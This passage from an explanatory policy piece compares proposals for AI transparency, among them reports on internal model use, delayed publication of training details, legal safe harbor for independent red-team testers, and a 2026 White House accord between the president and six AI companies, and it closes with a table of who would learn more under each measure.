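Charnock and colleagues want companies to report on models they use internally, which would fill a gap in both SB 53 and the EU's Code. To protect trade secrets, they suggest giving some facts to regulators first and publishing them after a short delay. A company could also report the share, rather than the amount, of its computing power that goes to internal models.

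Delayed disclosure would suit training details too. A law could require labs to publish a model's parameter count, compute and data mixture, for example, two years after release, when rivals would gain little from them. That would answer much of the competitive objection and let researchers check old results against the facts. People who fear that the details would help a hostile state catch up would still object, as would a lab that still used the same methods.

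A company's terms of use may forbid independent testers from doing the kind of probing that finds dangerous behaviour, so a researcher who tries it could lose her account or be sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. A law could make that protection permanent. The protection would produce more evidence about how closed models behave while revealing almost no trade secrets, but testers still wouldn't see the training data.

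### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on advanced AI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

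| Measure | Who would learn more | Would it help other scientists understand how a model was made? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | The public and the Federal Trade Commission | Partly, if the rules were specific |
| TRAIN Act | Individual copyright owners | No |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The Department of Energy | No |
| Reports on internal use | Mainly regulators and evaluators | Hardly |
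| Protection for independent testers | Anyone who reads the testers' findings | Only indirectly |
| White House accord | The companies' auditors | No |

The accord most resembles Illinois' audits, since both rely on an auditor to examine what the public can't see. But Illinois can require an audit, while a company is free to stop following the accord. Like the pledges to embed outside evaluators, the accord could make the labs safer without making them more open to other scientists.
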